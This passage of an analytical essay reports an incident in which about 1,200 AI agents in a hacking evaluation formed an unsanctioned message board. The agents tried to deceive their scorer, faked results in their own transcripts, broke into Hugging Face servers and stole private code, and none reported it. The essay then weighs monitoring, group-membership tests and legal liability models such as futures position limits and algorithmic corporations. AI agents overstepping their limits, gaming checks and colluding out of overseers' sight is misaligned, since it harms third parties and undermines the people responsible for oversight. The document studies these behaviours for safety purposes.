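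OpenAI hadn't given the agents any way to communicate, but they all used the same internal service to install software. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task used this service to post a request for help, and other agents found it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. During this period, agents got past their isolation and altered some of the records of their own actions.

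Most of the agents were trying to cheat. They soon worked out what the flags were, but they believed that the test's scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the scorer. The group attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

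On July 11, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early the next morning, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

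About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, even without permission, and that training had reinforced this. So although the agents had no common parent, most of them shared a learned tendency to look for each other.

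### Separate budgets, pooled work

Each agent had its own budget, and some budgets were large enough for several days of work. OpenAI removed the exact sizes from Wijk and colleagues' report, so outsiders can't calculate the total. In the contracts that Ye and Tan designed, a parent passes part of its budget to a subagent. The agents on the message board shared results without transferring any budget. Each used its own tokens to build a tool or run an experiment, then posted the result for everyone. A ledger of each agent's spending could therefore have shown every agent within its limit, even though the group was drawing on the work of 1,200 agents.

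Work could also continue after an agent's budget ran out. About ten hours after the board began, its founder heard from a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research" and sent it a file of notes. The newcomer became the board's main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Notes that agents saved on the board also survived restarts and the end of a run.

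Agents often mentioned how much budget they had left when they asked for help, offered it or assigned work. One agent that later directed much of the attack reasoned that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". Another also thought it had enough budget for exploratory research. An agent with an impossible task can't raise its own score much by continuing to work on it, so nearly all of its budget is available for other agents' projects.

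The coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters, to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to try experiments that might ruin their own runs. One series of experiments tested what the scorer did after an agent handed in its answer. An agent stops running at that point, so only the others can use what it finds out. Several attempts on July 10 failed. The next day, a recruit with technical help from at least half a dozen other agents sent back part of the answer.

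A simple calculation shows why recruiters would look for such agents. Let $p$ be the chance that an agent would still pass its own task. Suppose that an experiment ruins this chance but raises the chance of passing by $\delta$ for each of $m$ other agents. The expected number of passes in the group then rises if

$$m\delta > p.$$

If, to use invented numbers, $p$ = 2%, $m$ = 300 and $\delta$ = 1%, the group gives up 0.02 expected passes and gains 3. An agent's $p$ falls as its budget runs down, so with separate budgets the group regularly had agents with little to lose. An agent that cared only about its own score would still refuse, because it would give up $p$ and gain nothing.

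Some experiments ended badly. In one, an agent with little budget left agreed to test a way of forcing a restart and promised to report back, but its transcript ends right after the experiment. Within ten minutes, other agents on the board had warned everyone not to repeat it.

The persuasion also worked on agents with plenty of budget. One agent with a very large budget left worried that ending its run early would lose it the chance of passing. Other agents told it to go ahead, and it agreed because it thought the scorer would fail it anyway. Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out what happened next. Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours because it didn't want to give up its remaining budget. It appears to have given in after another agent argued that the information would save hundreds of other agents.

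The agent that first proposed experimenting on the scorer was more careful with its own run. It considered an ambitious test, decided the risk of failing its task was too high, and removed the test minutes before submitting its answer.

OpenAI found that individual budgets still mattered: agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the board, since they had more time to explore their surroundings. Smaller budgets would probably have meant fewer participants and fewer agents able to coordinate for days. But they would also have left more agents close to using up their budgets, and recruiters wanted those agents.

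### How far the group acted as one

The attack is the best evidence that the agents acted as a group. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. This figure describes only the board's established members, so it can't be generalized to the models as a whole. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents that OpenAI started ever took part in the board.

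The main coordinator also directed some of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it, sometimes through several other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 48%. The coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, but its share had fallen to about 5% by July 11, when other agents were directing the attack.

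Agents often followed rules they had made up themselves. An owner could tell others to wait, and members could veto a plan. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Some agents signed messages cryptographically so others could check who had sent an order.

But the rules often failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky plan. Another objected that someone had changed a shared file despite its instruction to wait. OpenAI quotes a message in which an agent reported that others were blocking its work and had "ignored our pause requests". The main coordinator reported too much duplicated work, and at least two agents independently invented the same mailbox system.

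Some agents limited what they would do for the group. One judged the activity against Hugging Face malicious and decided to stay out. Another kept using stolen access but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. In a few cases, an agent offered to help another only if it got help in return. This suggests that the agents still had separate interests.

Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The researchers did not check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, the agents had similar goals to begin with, and most didn't need an order to join.

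Wijk and colleagues say it is also hard to tell how much of the group's coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived single agent probably couldn't have reached. Some experiments needed a second agent to receive the result. But by July 13 the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

This loose kind of cooperation may be enough to treat the agents as one for a safety limit. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and posted them, and by the next day hundreds of agents were taking part in the attack. They didn't need a common plan to use what another agent had found. Conflicts between them wasted effort but did little to protect Hugging Face.

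### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

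A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and shut it down. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, so they took the service offline and rebuilt it. This erased the old messages as a side effect. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7, and agents had a new message board the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or how much the communication mattered. They therefore repaired the service and blocked the known routes to higher access, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a tendency to look for each other.

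The June 27 decision is easier to understand if the responders were thinking about single agents. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test is doing something close to its task, and stopping a large evaluation is expensive. But no agent's task involved exchanging messages with agents in other runs. Those messages were a sign that OpenAI had lost the isolation its other precautions depended on, which was a good reason to stop.

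The alert that exposed the agents came on July 19, eleven days after the new board appeared and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Stopping a whole group requires a complete list of its members. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down every run of the research model's family, but it then found another version, which it stopped on July 29.

None of the agents told a human about the hacking or cheating, though a search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. This is a reason not to rely on members of a group to report each other, even when some of them recognise that the group is doing something wrong.

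### What one transcript can show

A monitor that read each transcript separately would probably have detected the attack. Many agents wrote plainly that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so "We should continue." OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after the incident and doesn't say how many false alarms the monitor produces.

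OpenAI also applied the reviewing model from its coding tool, Codex, to runs involved in the attack. In preliminary tests, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Neither report measures whether a monitor does better when it reviews several agents together, or how much more this costs.

Single transcripts are much less useful for understanding the group. If an agent crashes its own run as an experiment for the others, its transcript may look like a failed test. If one agent finds a password and another uses it, each transcript contains only half of the theft. Messages on the board were so short and full of private names that the investigators could make little sense of them without seeing what the sender and the readers were doing at the time.

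Wijk and colleagues misread part of the attack when they had only a partial record. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion and which contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. From these, they thought that a word appearing in many messages was the name of a phase in a joint project. They learned only on their third visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts, that the word was the main coordinator's name and that agents had successfully faked some of the results in their transcripts.

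The full reconstruction used about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. The board had far more entries than messages because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, auditing 20,000 agents would cost $6 million, although a routine check wouldn't need the same detail.

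No person could have read this much in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which often ran as large trees of subagents. These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large part of the data for a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive.

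GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had, particularly since it had just read thousands of messages about agents helping each other. An auditor that runs on the same model as the group it audits may share the group's errors and perhaps be biased in its favor, like a reviewer from the same agent tree.

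### A record of the whole group

Many of the investigators' difficulties came from information that OpenAI hadn't recorded or couldn't easily retrieve. A useful record of a group would need at least these items:

| What to record | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| An identity for each run that the agent can't choose | Agents named themselves, and one accidentally set off an action by posting under another's name |
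| Who wrote and who read each message on a shared service | Many runs at first shared one login, and the investigators later had to match readers with writers using AI |
| The time of every action | The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate the rest |
| Activity before a restart | Restarts erased 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board |
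| Each agent's remaining budget and whose project it is working on | Recruiters could find agents that were running out, but OpenAI had no account of the group's total work |
| A copy that no agent can change | At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, all apparently small tests |
| Earlier alerts about the same service or model | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board |

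The time estimates were usually accurate. When the investigators tested their method on known times, half the errors were below about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. They also traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. This shows that a group's history can be recovered afterwards, but the recovery took three visits and a lot of computing. If the service had logged the sender and readers of each message, much of this work would have been unnecessary.

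The two reports seem to conflict on the faked results. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found faked results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The reports may cover different logs. Until that is clear, a transcript from the agent's own environment seems a weak basis for an audit.

By August 26, OpenAI had extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. It planned to cover every run with access to tools. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule would probably have stopped the run if it had been in place on June 27, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

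OpenAI was also developing a tool to stop all runs of the same kind of agent or test at once, and a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination across runs. The tool would be useful even when nobody knows which agents are cooperating. It would also stop uninvolved agents, but that does little harm in an evaluation that OpenAI can repeat. OpenAI's plan doesn't include a limit on what cooperating agents may use in total.

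### Which membership test would have worked?

Neither report asks this question, so what follows is analysis, not a finding.

A limit based on descent would have treated each of the 1,200 agents, with any subagents of its own, as a separate group, because none of them had to start another agent to join the board. A designer could count OpenAI's launching software as the common parent, but that would group together tens of thousands of agents, most of which never saw the board.

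Grouping agents by owner has the same problem, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. A cap on their total would have to be high enough for the whole evaluation. If 20,000 agents have equal budgets, 700 of them can use up their budgets and account for only 3.5% of the total. Ownership is a much better test for deciding which agents to stop in an emergency.

A control test could have linked the main coordinator to perhaps a third of the agents, going by the sample of 30, and other coordinators to more. But it would have missed agents that joined without an order. Control also moved from one agent to another within days, so the test's list of members would soon have been out of date.

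A test based on communication fits this case better. It puts two agents in the same group once one reads a message the other has written. Three hours after the first message on the main board, this test could have linked 53 agents, about two days before the agents first got internal data out of Hugging Face. If the 53 had then had to share a single agent's budget, most would have had to stop. Even without a shared budget, an alert at that point would have given OpenAI time to close the board.

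However, the rule can also link unrelated agents. All of OpenAI's agents that installed software used the same service, and an agent may receive a stored copy of a package that another agent requested earlier. If that counts as communication, the rule puts ordinary users of the service in the group.

Even a small rate of mistaken links can produce a huge group, because members of members count too. Suppose there are $n$ agents and the rule links any two innocent agents by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. Each agent then has about $c = n\varepsilon$ false links. If the mistakes are independent and $c$ is above 1, a large share $S$ of all the agents ends up in one group, where

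$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

If there are 20,000 agents and the rule wrongly links one pair in 10,000, $c$ is 2 and $S$ is about 80%, so roughly 16,000 agents would share one budget without having cooperated. The false groups stay small if $c$ is below 1, but keeping it there requires a more accurate rule as the number of agents grows.

A narrower rule could count only text an agent wrote itself, or require messages in both directions. This would leave out most software downloads, but agents could try to disguise messages as ordinary requests. It would also miss agents that only read the board and used what they found there.

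Grouping agents by whether they communicated can also be unfair. The agent that read about the attack and refused to join would share a budget with the attackers. A hostile agent could also post a message where many others would read it, then use up the budget they all shared. So it seems better for contact between agents to trigger an investigation than to merge their budgets automatically.

In OpenAI's evaluation, though, the agents weren't supposed to exchange any messages. A single message was a violation, so OpenAI didn't need to know how large the group was or who led it before stepping in. Cases are harder on services where agents from many companies may legitimately read the same pages and talk to each other, because showing that they are pursuing a common plan takes evidence other than contact.

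## Position limits and AI liability: legal tests for counting several actors as one

Financial regulators have long had to decide when separate traders are acting together. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In some US futures markets, a trader may hold only a limited number of contracts, because someone with a very large position could move prices. The limit would be useless if traders could avoid it by opening another account.

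The caps and the rules for adding up accounts are in *Limits on Positions*, part 150 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces them, set out the current approach to adding up accounts in *Aggregation of Positions* (2016). As the text stood in August 2026, a trader has to count, along with her own positions:

- all positions in any account whose trading she controls, directly or indirectly
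- all positions in any account in which she has an ownership interest of 10% or more
- the positions of anyone with whom she has an "expressed or implied agreement or understanding", as if the two were one person.

Position-limit rules use the control, ownership and agreement tests, and meeting any one of them is enough to count several accounts as one. The rules have no counterpart to the descent test, since trading accounts don't start other trading accounts.

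### Two accounts and one cap

Suppose the cap on a wheat contract is 1,000 (an invented figure). Ines has bought 700 contracts in her own account and a trading company has bought 600, so each is under the cap. If Ines owns 10% of the company, she has to count all 600 of its contracts, not just a tenth of them, and her total of 1,300 is over the cap. If she owns 9%, she counts none of them unless she controls the company's trading or has an agreement with it.

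A threshold like this gives people a reason to stay just below it. Ines could buy 6% of the company and have her brother buy another 6%. But if the two are acting under an agreement, the regulation treats their shares as one person's, so Ines has 12% and the 600 contracts count.

The cap applies to the net position, meaning contracts to buy minus contracts to sell. If the company had sold 600 contracts instead, Ines's total would be only 100. This is presumably why the regulation lets some affiliated companies choose to be counted together even when they qualify for an exemption. A limit on harmful actions by AI agents couldn't work this way, because one agent's helpful actions don't undo another's data leak.

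The regulation also sets a total for each person rather than sorting accounts into separate groups, so the same contracts can count towards more than one person's total. If Omar owns 30% of the same company, its 600 contracts count in full towards his cap as well as Ines's. But Ines and Omar don't have to count each other's positions unless they have an agreement.

A rule for AI agents could usefully keep a separate total for each owner or coordinator. A few mistaken links would then be much less likely to merge thousands of agents into one group, because two people would not be connected to each other just because they are both connected to the same agent.

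### How traders show that they are independent

Counting the company's contracts against Ines would be harsh if she did not know what it was trading. She can claim an exemption if she and the company meet five conditions and she files a notice. The table lists these requirements with their nearest equivalents for two AI agents. The equivalents are an analogy and are not part of any law.

| Requirement for traders | Equivalent for AI agents | Difficulty |
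|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's trading decisions | no shared messages, memory or files | agents may find a channel that nobody gave them |
| They use separately developed, independent trading systems | different models, instructions and tools | two copies of one model fail |
| Written procedures and separate locations keep each one's trades from the other | separate networks and access keys | distance means nothing to software |
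| They share no employees who control trading | no common lead agent | a harness sees only its own agent tree |
| Risk managers can't pass one's trades or strategy to the other's traders | a shared monitor that reports only to people | the monitor must have no way to write to the agents |
| A senior officer certifies all this in a notice | a person signs for the agents | someone has to know who owns them |

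Position-limit rules count linked accounts together unless the trader shows that they should be counted separately. Putting the same burden of proof on the people who run AI agents seems right, because they can see how the agents are connected, while an outsider would have to reconstruct the connections from transcripts.

A second exemption covers institutions, such as banks and insurers, that hand client accounts to an independent manager. The institution doesn't have to add those accounts to its own, but the manager must count everything it trades toward a single cap. A manager that trades 600 contracts for one client and 500 for another is over a cap of 1,000.

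This exemption doesn't apply in the "spot month" of contracts that end in physical delivery. The spot month is roughly the last stretch before a contract expires, when someone with a large position can most easily squeeze traders who still have to find wheat to deliver. A rule for AI agents could similarly give two agents that had shown their independence separate budgets for research but one shared allowance for irreversible changes to a live system.

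Another provision overrides all the exemptions. A person who holds or controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must add up the positions in them, however independent the accounts look.

The system depends heavily on traders' honesty, because a notice takes effect as soon as a trader submits it, without any approval. According to the CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026), traders don't currently submit the notices. The federal regulator therefore has no file of who claims to be independent, although the duty to add up linked accounts still applies. Industry groups had asked for relief from the 2016 rule, and CFTC staff granted some of it in a no-action letter, which is a statement that staff won't recommend enforcement if a firm does not comply with a rule. Staff have issued similar letters since. However, CME Group's *Position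 Limits*, a guidance page from a company that runs several US futures exchanges, asks traders who want an exemption to file with the exchange.

### Which parts would work for AI agents

The agreement test is the most promising because it doesn't require a common owner or a chain of command. An "implied" understanding is enough, so a regulator doesn't have to find a contract or an order. The 1,200 agents that shared a message board in July 2026 would probably have met this test.

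The requirement for separately developed systems is much harder to transfer. On a strict reading, all agents that run on the same model would fail it, including agents that belong to strangers and have never exchanged a message. The provision on identical strategies is narrower because it covers only accounts that one person holds or controls. It therefore does not cover ten thousand customers who each run the same trading model in their own accounts. Each customer has a full cap, even if all the copies buy wheat on the same morning.

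Under the regulation, a futures broker that runs a trading program for its customers doesn't have to count their accounts as its own if someone else directs the trading, the broker keeps only the control it needs to supervise, and each trading decision is independent of the accounts in which the broker has a stake. An AI company that supplies trading agents might argue that it is in the same position. The regulation doesn't settle whether a company "controls" trades that its model chooses.

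Other parts work only if somebody knows who the owners are. The 10% test requires a register of ownership, and a senior officer must sign the notice. These requirements are reasonable in futures markets because every position is held in an account opened under a name, but an AI agent can act through a free website, a stolen access key or a stranger's computer, so its owner may be unknown.

### Linking an act to a person, and to an AI

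Arbel and colleagues start from this difficulty. In their story, a householder finds that her internet connection ran through a defence contractor's network, and she asks Claude to find out what went wrong. It reports that the Qwen agents consulted an outside mapping service called MeshBoost and passed the results to the Claude and GPT agents, which worked out new settings together. Something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the illegal route. MeshBoost's operators blame data from users, the Qwen agents shut down months ago, and nobody admits to running the Claude agent that gave the approval.

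One of the two problems mixed up here is how to connect the act to a human who might be responsible, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. People will often resist such checks. Criminals want to stay hidden, and even careful users have something to gain if nobody can trace their agents to them, because they might be sued for the agents' mistakes. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

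The other problem is sorting the AIs themselves into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues call this "thick" identity. They want it because they think the law will need to penalize AIs directly. They ask readers to imagine a legal system that could punish only Walmart when one of its employees murdered people. Sometimes Walmart could have prevented the murders by screening or supervising the employee better, but often it couldn't have, and the employee was best placed to prevent them.

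They argue that the same holds for AI agents, whose owners can't foresee or watch every decision and may be dead, bankrupt or in another country. They rely only on an agent's tendency to avoid actions that would deprive it of the means to reach its goal, and don't claim that AIs are conscious or fear punishment.

Penalties on AIs work only if the unit being penalized is the right size. In a hypothetical example, an agent can gain $10,000 from a harmful act, has a 50% chance of getting caught, and faces a $50,000 penalty if caught. The expected penalty is $25,000, so a competent agent would refrain.

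Now suppose the law wrongly treats the agent and nine others with unrelated goals as one unit, and the ten share the penalty equally. The wrongdoer expects to lose only

$$0.5 \times \frac{\$50{,}000}{10} = \$2{,}500,$$

so the act pays. The other nine would have a reason to keep an eye on it, which helps if they are able to.

Choosing too small a unit can be just as bad. Suppose ten copies share one goal and hold $5,000 each, and the law takes money only from the copy that acted. The group again expects to lose $2,500 and gain $10,000. Arbel and colleagues add that members of such a group would help mislead the court. In their twins example, if Anna and Betty don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did and transfer her own savings to Betty before anyone can seize them.

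### The algorithmic corporation

Their solution is a new legal entity that a human owns and AIs run, called the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. To form one, the owner would enter it in a public register under her name, and it would get a unique number. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its property could include money, stock in a warehouse, licences and, most importantly, the computing power its AIs run on.

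The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key. Whatever the manager signs with that key is legally an act of the A-corp. The manager can also issue tokens that let other AIs do specific things for a limited time. In the internet example, one Claude might be able to view the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. GPT-7 could read the settings to give advice, but it couldn't bring in MeshBoost. Before a bank or a shop accepted an order, its software would check the signature and the token's scope against the register.

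Anything that holds a valid token acts for the A-corp, whether it is a copy, another company's model or a small script. This membership test doesn't require anyone to define a subagent, which Armstrong thought was close to impossible. The A-corp can't later argue that a subagent misunderstood its instructions, because the law would not recognise the subagent as a separate actor. Investigators could follow each token back to the master key, and from there to the owner.

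The tokens solve the thin problem for everything someone signs. For the thick problem, Arbel and colleagues rely on self-interest. An AI needs resources to pursue a goal, and the A-corp holds them. If the manager gives broad powers to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend the A-corp's money on its own projects or commit crimes that the A-corp has to pay for. The manager has no legal remedy, because the law recognises only the key.

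One example involves two copies of Claude, one asked to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the A-corp's key, it might first let the Copenhagen copy look up the price of a car to the airport, and give that copy more power only as it became confident that the two wanted compatible things. Managers who trust the wrong AIs will lose their A-corps' money, and those A-corps will go out of business. The surviving A-corps should therefore be the ones run by AIs with shared goals.

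### Would AIs with shared goals stay together?

This argument seems to prevent only units that are too large. It gives a manager good reasons to keep AIs with different goals out of its A-corp, but it doesn't give AIs with the same goals a strong reason to share one. They could run two A-corps that trade with each other and pass money back and forth. The twins who don't mind which of them succeeds would do this, with Anna keeping the savings while Betty takes the risks.

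Limited liability makes such a split attractive. Arbel and colleagues would generally let owners of A-corps lose only what they put in, as with ordinary companies. Let $k$ be the money in the A-corp that commits a harmful act, $H$ the damage, $p$ the chance of getting caught and $G$ the gain. The law can take at most the smaller of $H$ and $k$, so the act doesn't pay only if

$$p \cdot \min(H, k) > G.$$

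Suppose an A-corp with $1 million could earn $50,000 from a job that does $400,000 in damage, and that it is certain to get caught. It would owe $400,000, so it turns the job down. But if its owner registers a second A-corp with $5,000, the second one can take the job and pay its earnings to the first as a consulting fee. When the victims sue, they find at most $5,000. Courts can reverse payments made to cheat creditors, but the victims must first discover and prove the connection.

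Arbel and colleagues respond to this worry in a footnote. They expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage AIs from setting up large numbers of A-corps, and they point out that AT&T doesn't have millions of subsidiaries. This is a reasonable response to the worry that every copy would have its own A-corp, but a weak one to the example above, which needs only one extra A-corp.

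Ordinary companies split themselves up for this reason. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a taxi ran over a pedestrian. The taxi's company had two cabs and only the minimum insurance. Its owner had ten such companies. The court held that dividing the business this way was not enough by itself to make the owner personally liable. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be stricter with A-corps and to make owners pay when an A-corp has too little money for the risks it takes.

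A minimum capital requirement would also help, but it would have to be large. From the inequality, the capital $k$ must be more than $G/p$, the gain divided by the chance of detection. With a gain of $50,000 and a 50% chance of detection, every A-corp would need over $100,000, and few people would set that aside to get faster internet.

The approach used for position limits seems better. The law could add together the assets of all A-corps that share an owner or controller, or that have agreed to act together, and make the total available to victims. The public register would make common ownership easy to find, unless the owner registered an A-corp in a friend's name. Pooling assets would remove part of the protection that Arbel and colleagues hope will attract people to A-corps.

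An AI could also leave its helper outside the A-corp. Under the proposal, an act without a valid credential is not the A-corp's act, so a manager that wants something illegal done could give a helper instructions but no credential. Arbel and colleagues answer that such a helper would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers whose contracts a court will enforce. They admit that this won't be enough by itself. Some sellers want anonymous customers, others would rather not ask who their customers are, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no choice about dealing with it. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that do business with the public. They would also require companies to check that agents are registered, and companies that failed to check might have to share the liability.

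Compulsory checks would make it harder for an unregistered agent to rent servers or sell goods. They would do less to stop an agent that breaks into a server. Stolen tokens would also be a problem, because the signature would point to the victim.

Agreements between A-corps with different owners would be the hardest to detect. The register shows who signed an order but not why. If two A-corps agree to push up a price and each places an ordinary-looking order, all the signatures are valid. Once a joint plan is proved, the law already has ways to hold people responsible for it. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a member of a conspiracy can be guilty of crimes that another member commits to further it.

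Courts sometimes hold a whole group responsible because they can't tell who did what. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test couldn't distinguish between identical twins and neither man would admit to being the father. The court ordered both to pay child support. This kept the father from using his twin to avoid payment, but it also made the other man pay for his brother's child. The same approach would be much easier to justify for two copies of a model with the same owner than for agents belonging to two unrelated customers.

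### Objections

Many legal scholars would keep responsibility with humans. Jack Balkin has argued that robots and AI systems are not responsible persons, so the law's task is to divide rights and duties among the people around them. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl likewise want responsibility to remain with people and the firms that deploy agents. They would worry that something like an A-corp could let a careless firm blame the AI and lose only a small stake.

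Arbel and colleagues reply that the A-corp would not protect people who ordered a wrongful act or negligently built a dangerous system. They think holding the owner liable serves little purpose when she couldn't reasonably have prevented the harm. But an owner who can't control an agent can still decide whether to run it. If she had to pay for all the damage, she might choose a safer agent, buy insurance or do the job herself. Limited liability weakens that incentive and leaves victims to bear the rest of the loss. Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability if experience shows that owners need more exposure, and that change would answer most of this objection.

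Lynn LoPucki goes further and would ban algorithms from running businesses. He expects such businesses to be useful mainly for crime and to move to whichever place regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues think governments could prevent this by making registration a condition for selling in the United States or buying computing power. Their proposal assumes that the main suppliers of computing power cooperate across borders, and they themselves describe international coordination as slow and difficult.

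Another objection, on safety grounds, is that A-corps would give AIs money and legal powers that a hostile AI could save up for later. Arbel and colleagues respond that AIs will want resources anyway, and that it is better if they keep them where a court can see and seize them. An AI that can earn money legally also has more to lose by breaking the law. This argument is plausible for fraud or negligence, but much less reassuring for an act so harmful that no court could seize anything afterwards.

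The evidence for the whole mechanism is thin. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and watch how language models respond. At most, it can show that a model takes a penalty into account when the penalty is described to it. It can't test whether thousands of AIs with real assets would sort themselves by their goals, or whether they would split up to avoid paying.

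One could also start with tracing and leave the rest for later. Some researchers have proposed identifiers for AI systems that would link an agent to its user without making the AI liable. Starting there seems sensible because a register of owners and signed actions would be useful whatever the law later decides about AIs' own liability, and A-corps can't work without one. It would also be enough for a rule like the position limits, which depends on who owns, controls or cooperates with whom, and not on what any AI wants. Arbel and colleagues would object that tracing doesn't help when no human could have prevented the harm, but even then the authorities could use it to identify which agents to stop.

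### Laws already in force

The US laws that Arbel and colleagues discuss are related, but do not limit what a group of AI agents may do in total. Wyoming and Tennessee let organisations register as legal entities even if software rules replace human managers. Legislators wrote these statutes for groups that pool money on a blockchain, and Arbel and colleagues cite them mainly to show that A-corps would require only a small change to company law. They would not use a blockchain for A-corps, since blockchain users often want to be anonymous.

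California's SB 53 (2025) requires the developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk that a model evades human control. It doesn't specify how this requirement applies when a model runs as millions of copies or starts subagents. If one copy escapes its developer's control while the others don't, the law leaves open whether "the model" has escaped.

Position limits may be the closest thing to a working rule for groups of AI agents, although nobody wrote them for that purpose. They apply to whoever owns an account or controls its trading, and the test for adding up accounts is the same whether a person or a program picks the trades. Someone who runs a hundred AI traders in a hundred accounts of her own already has one cap for all of them.
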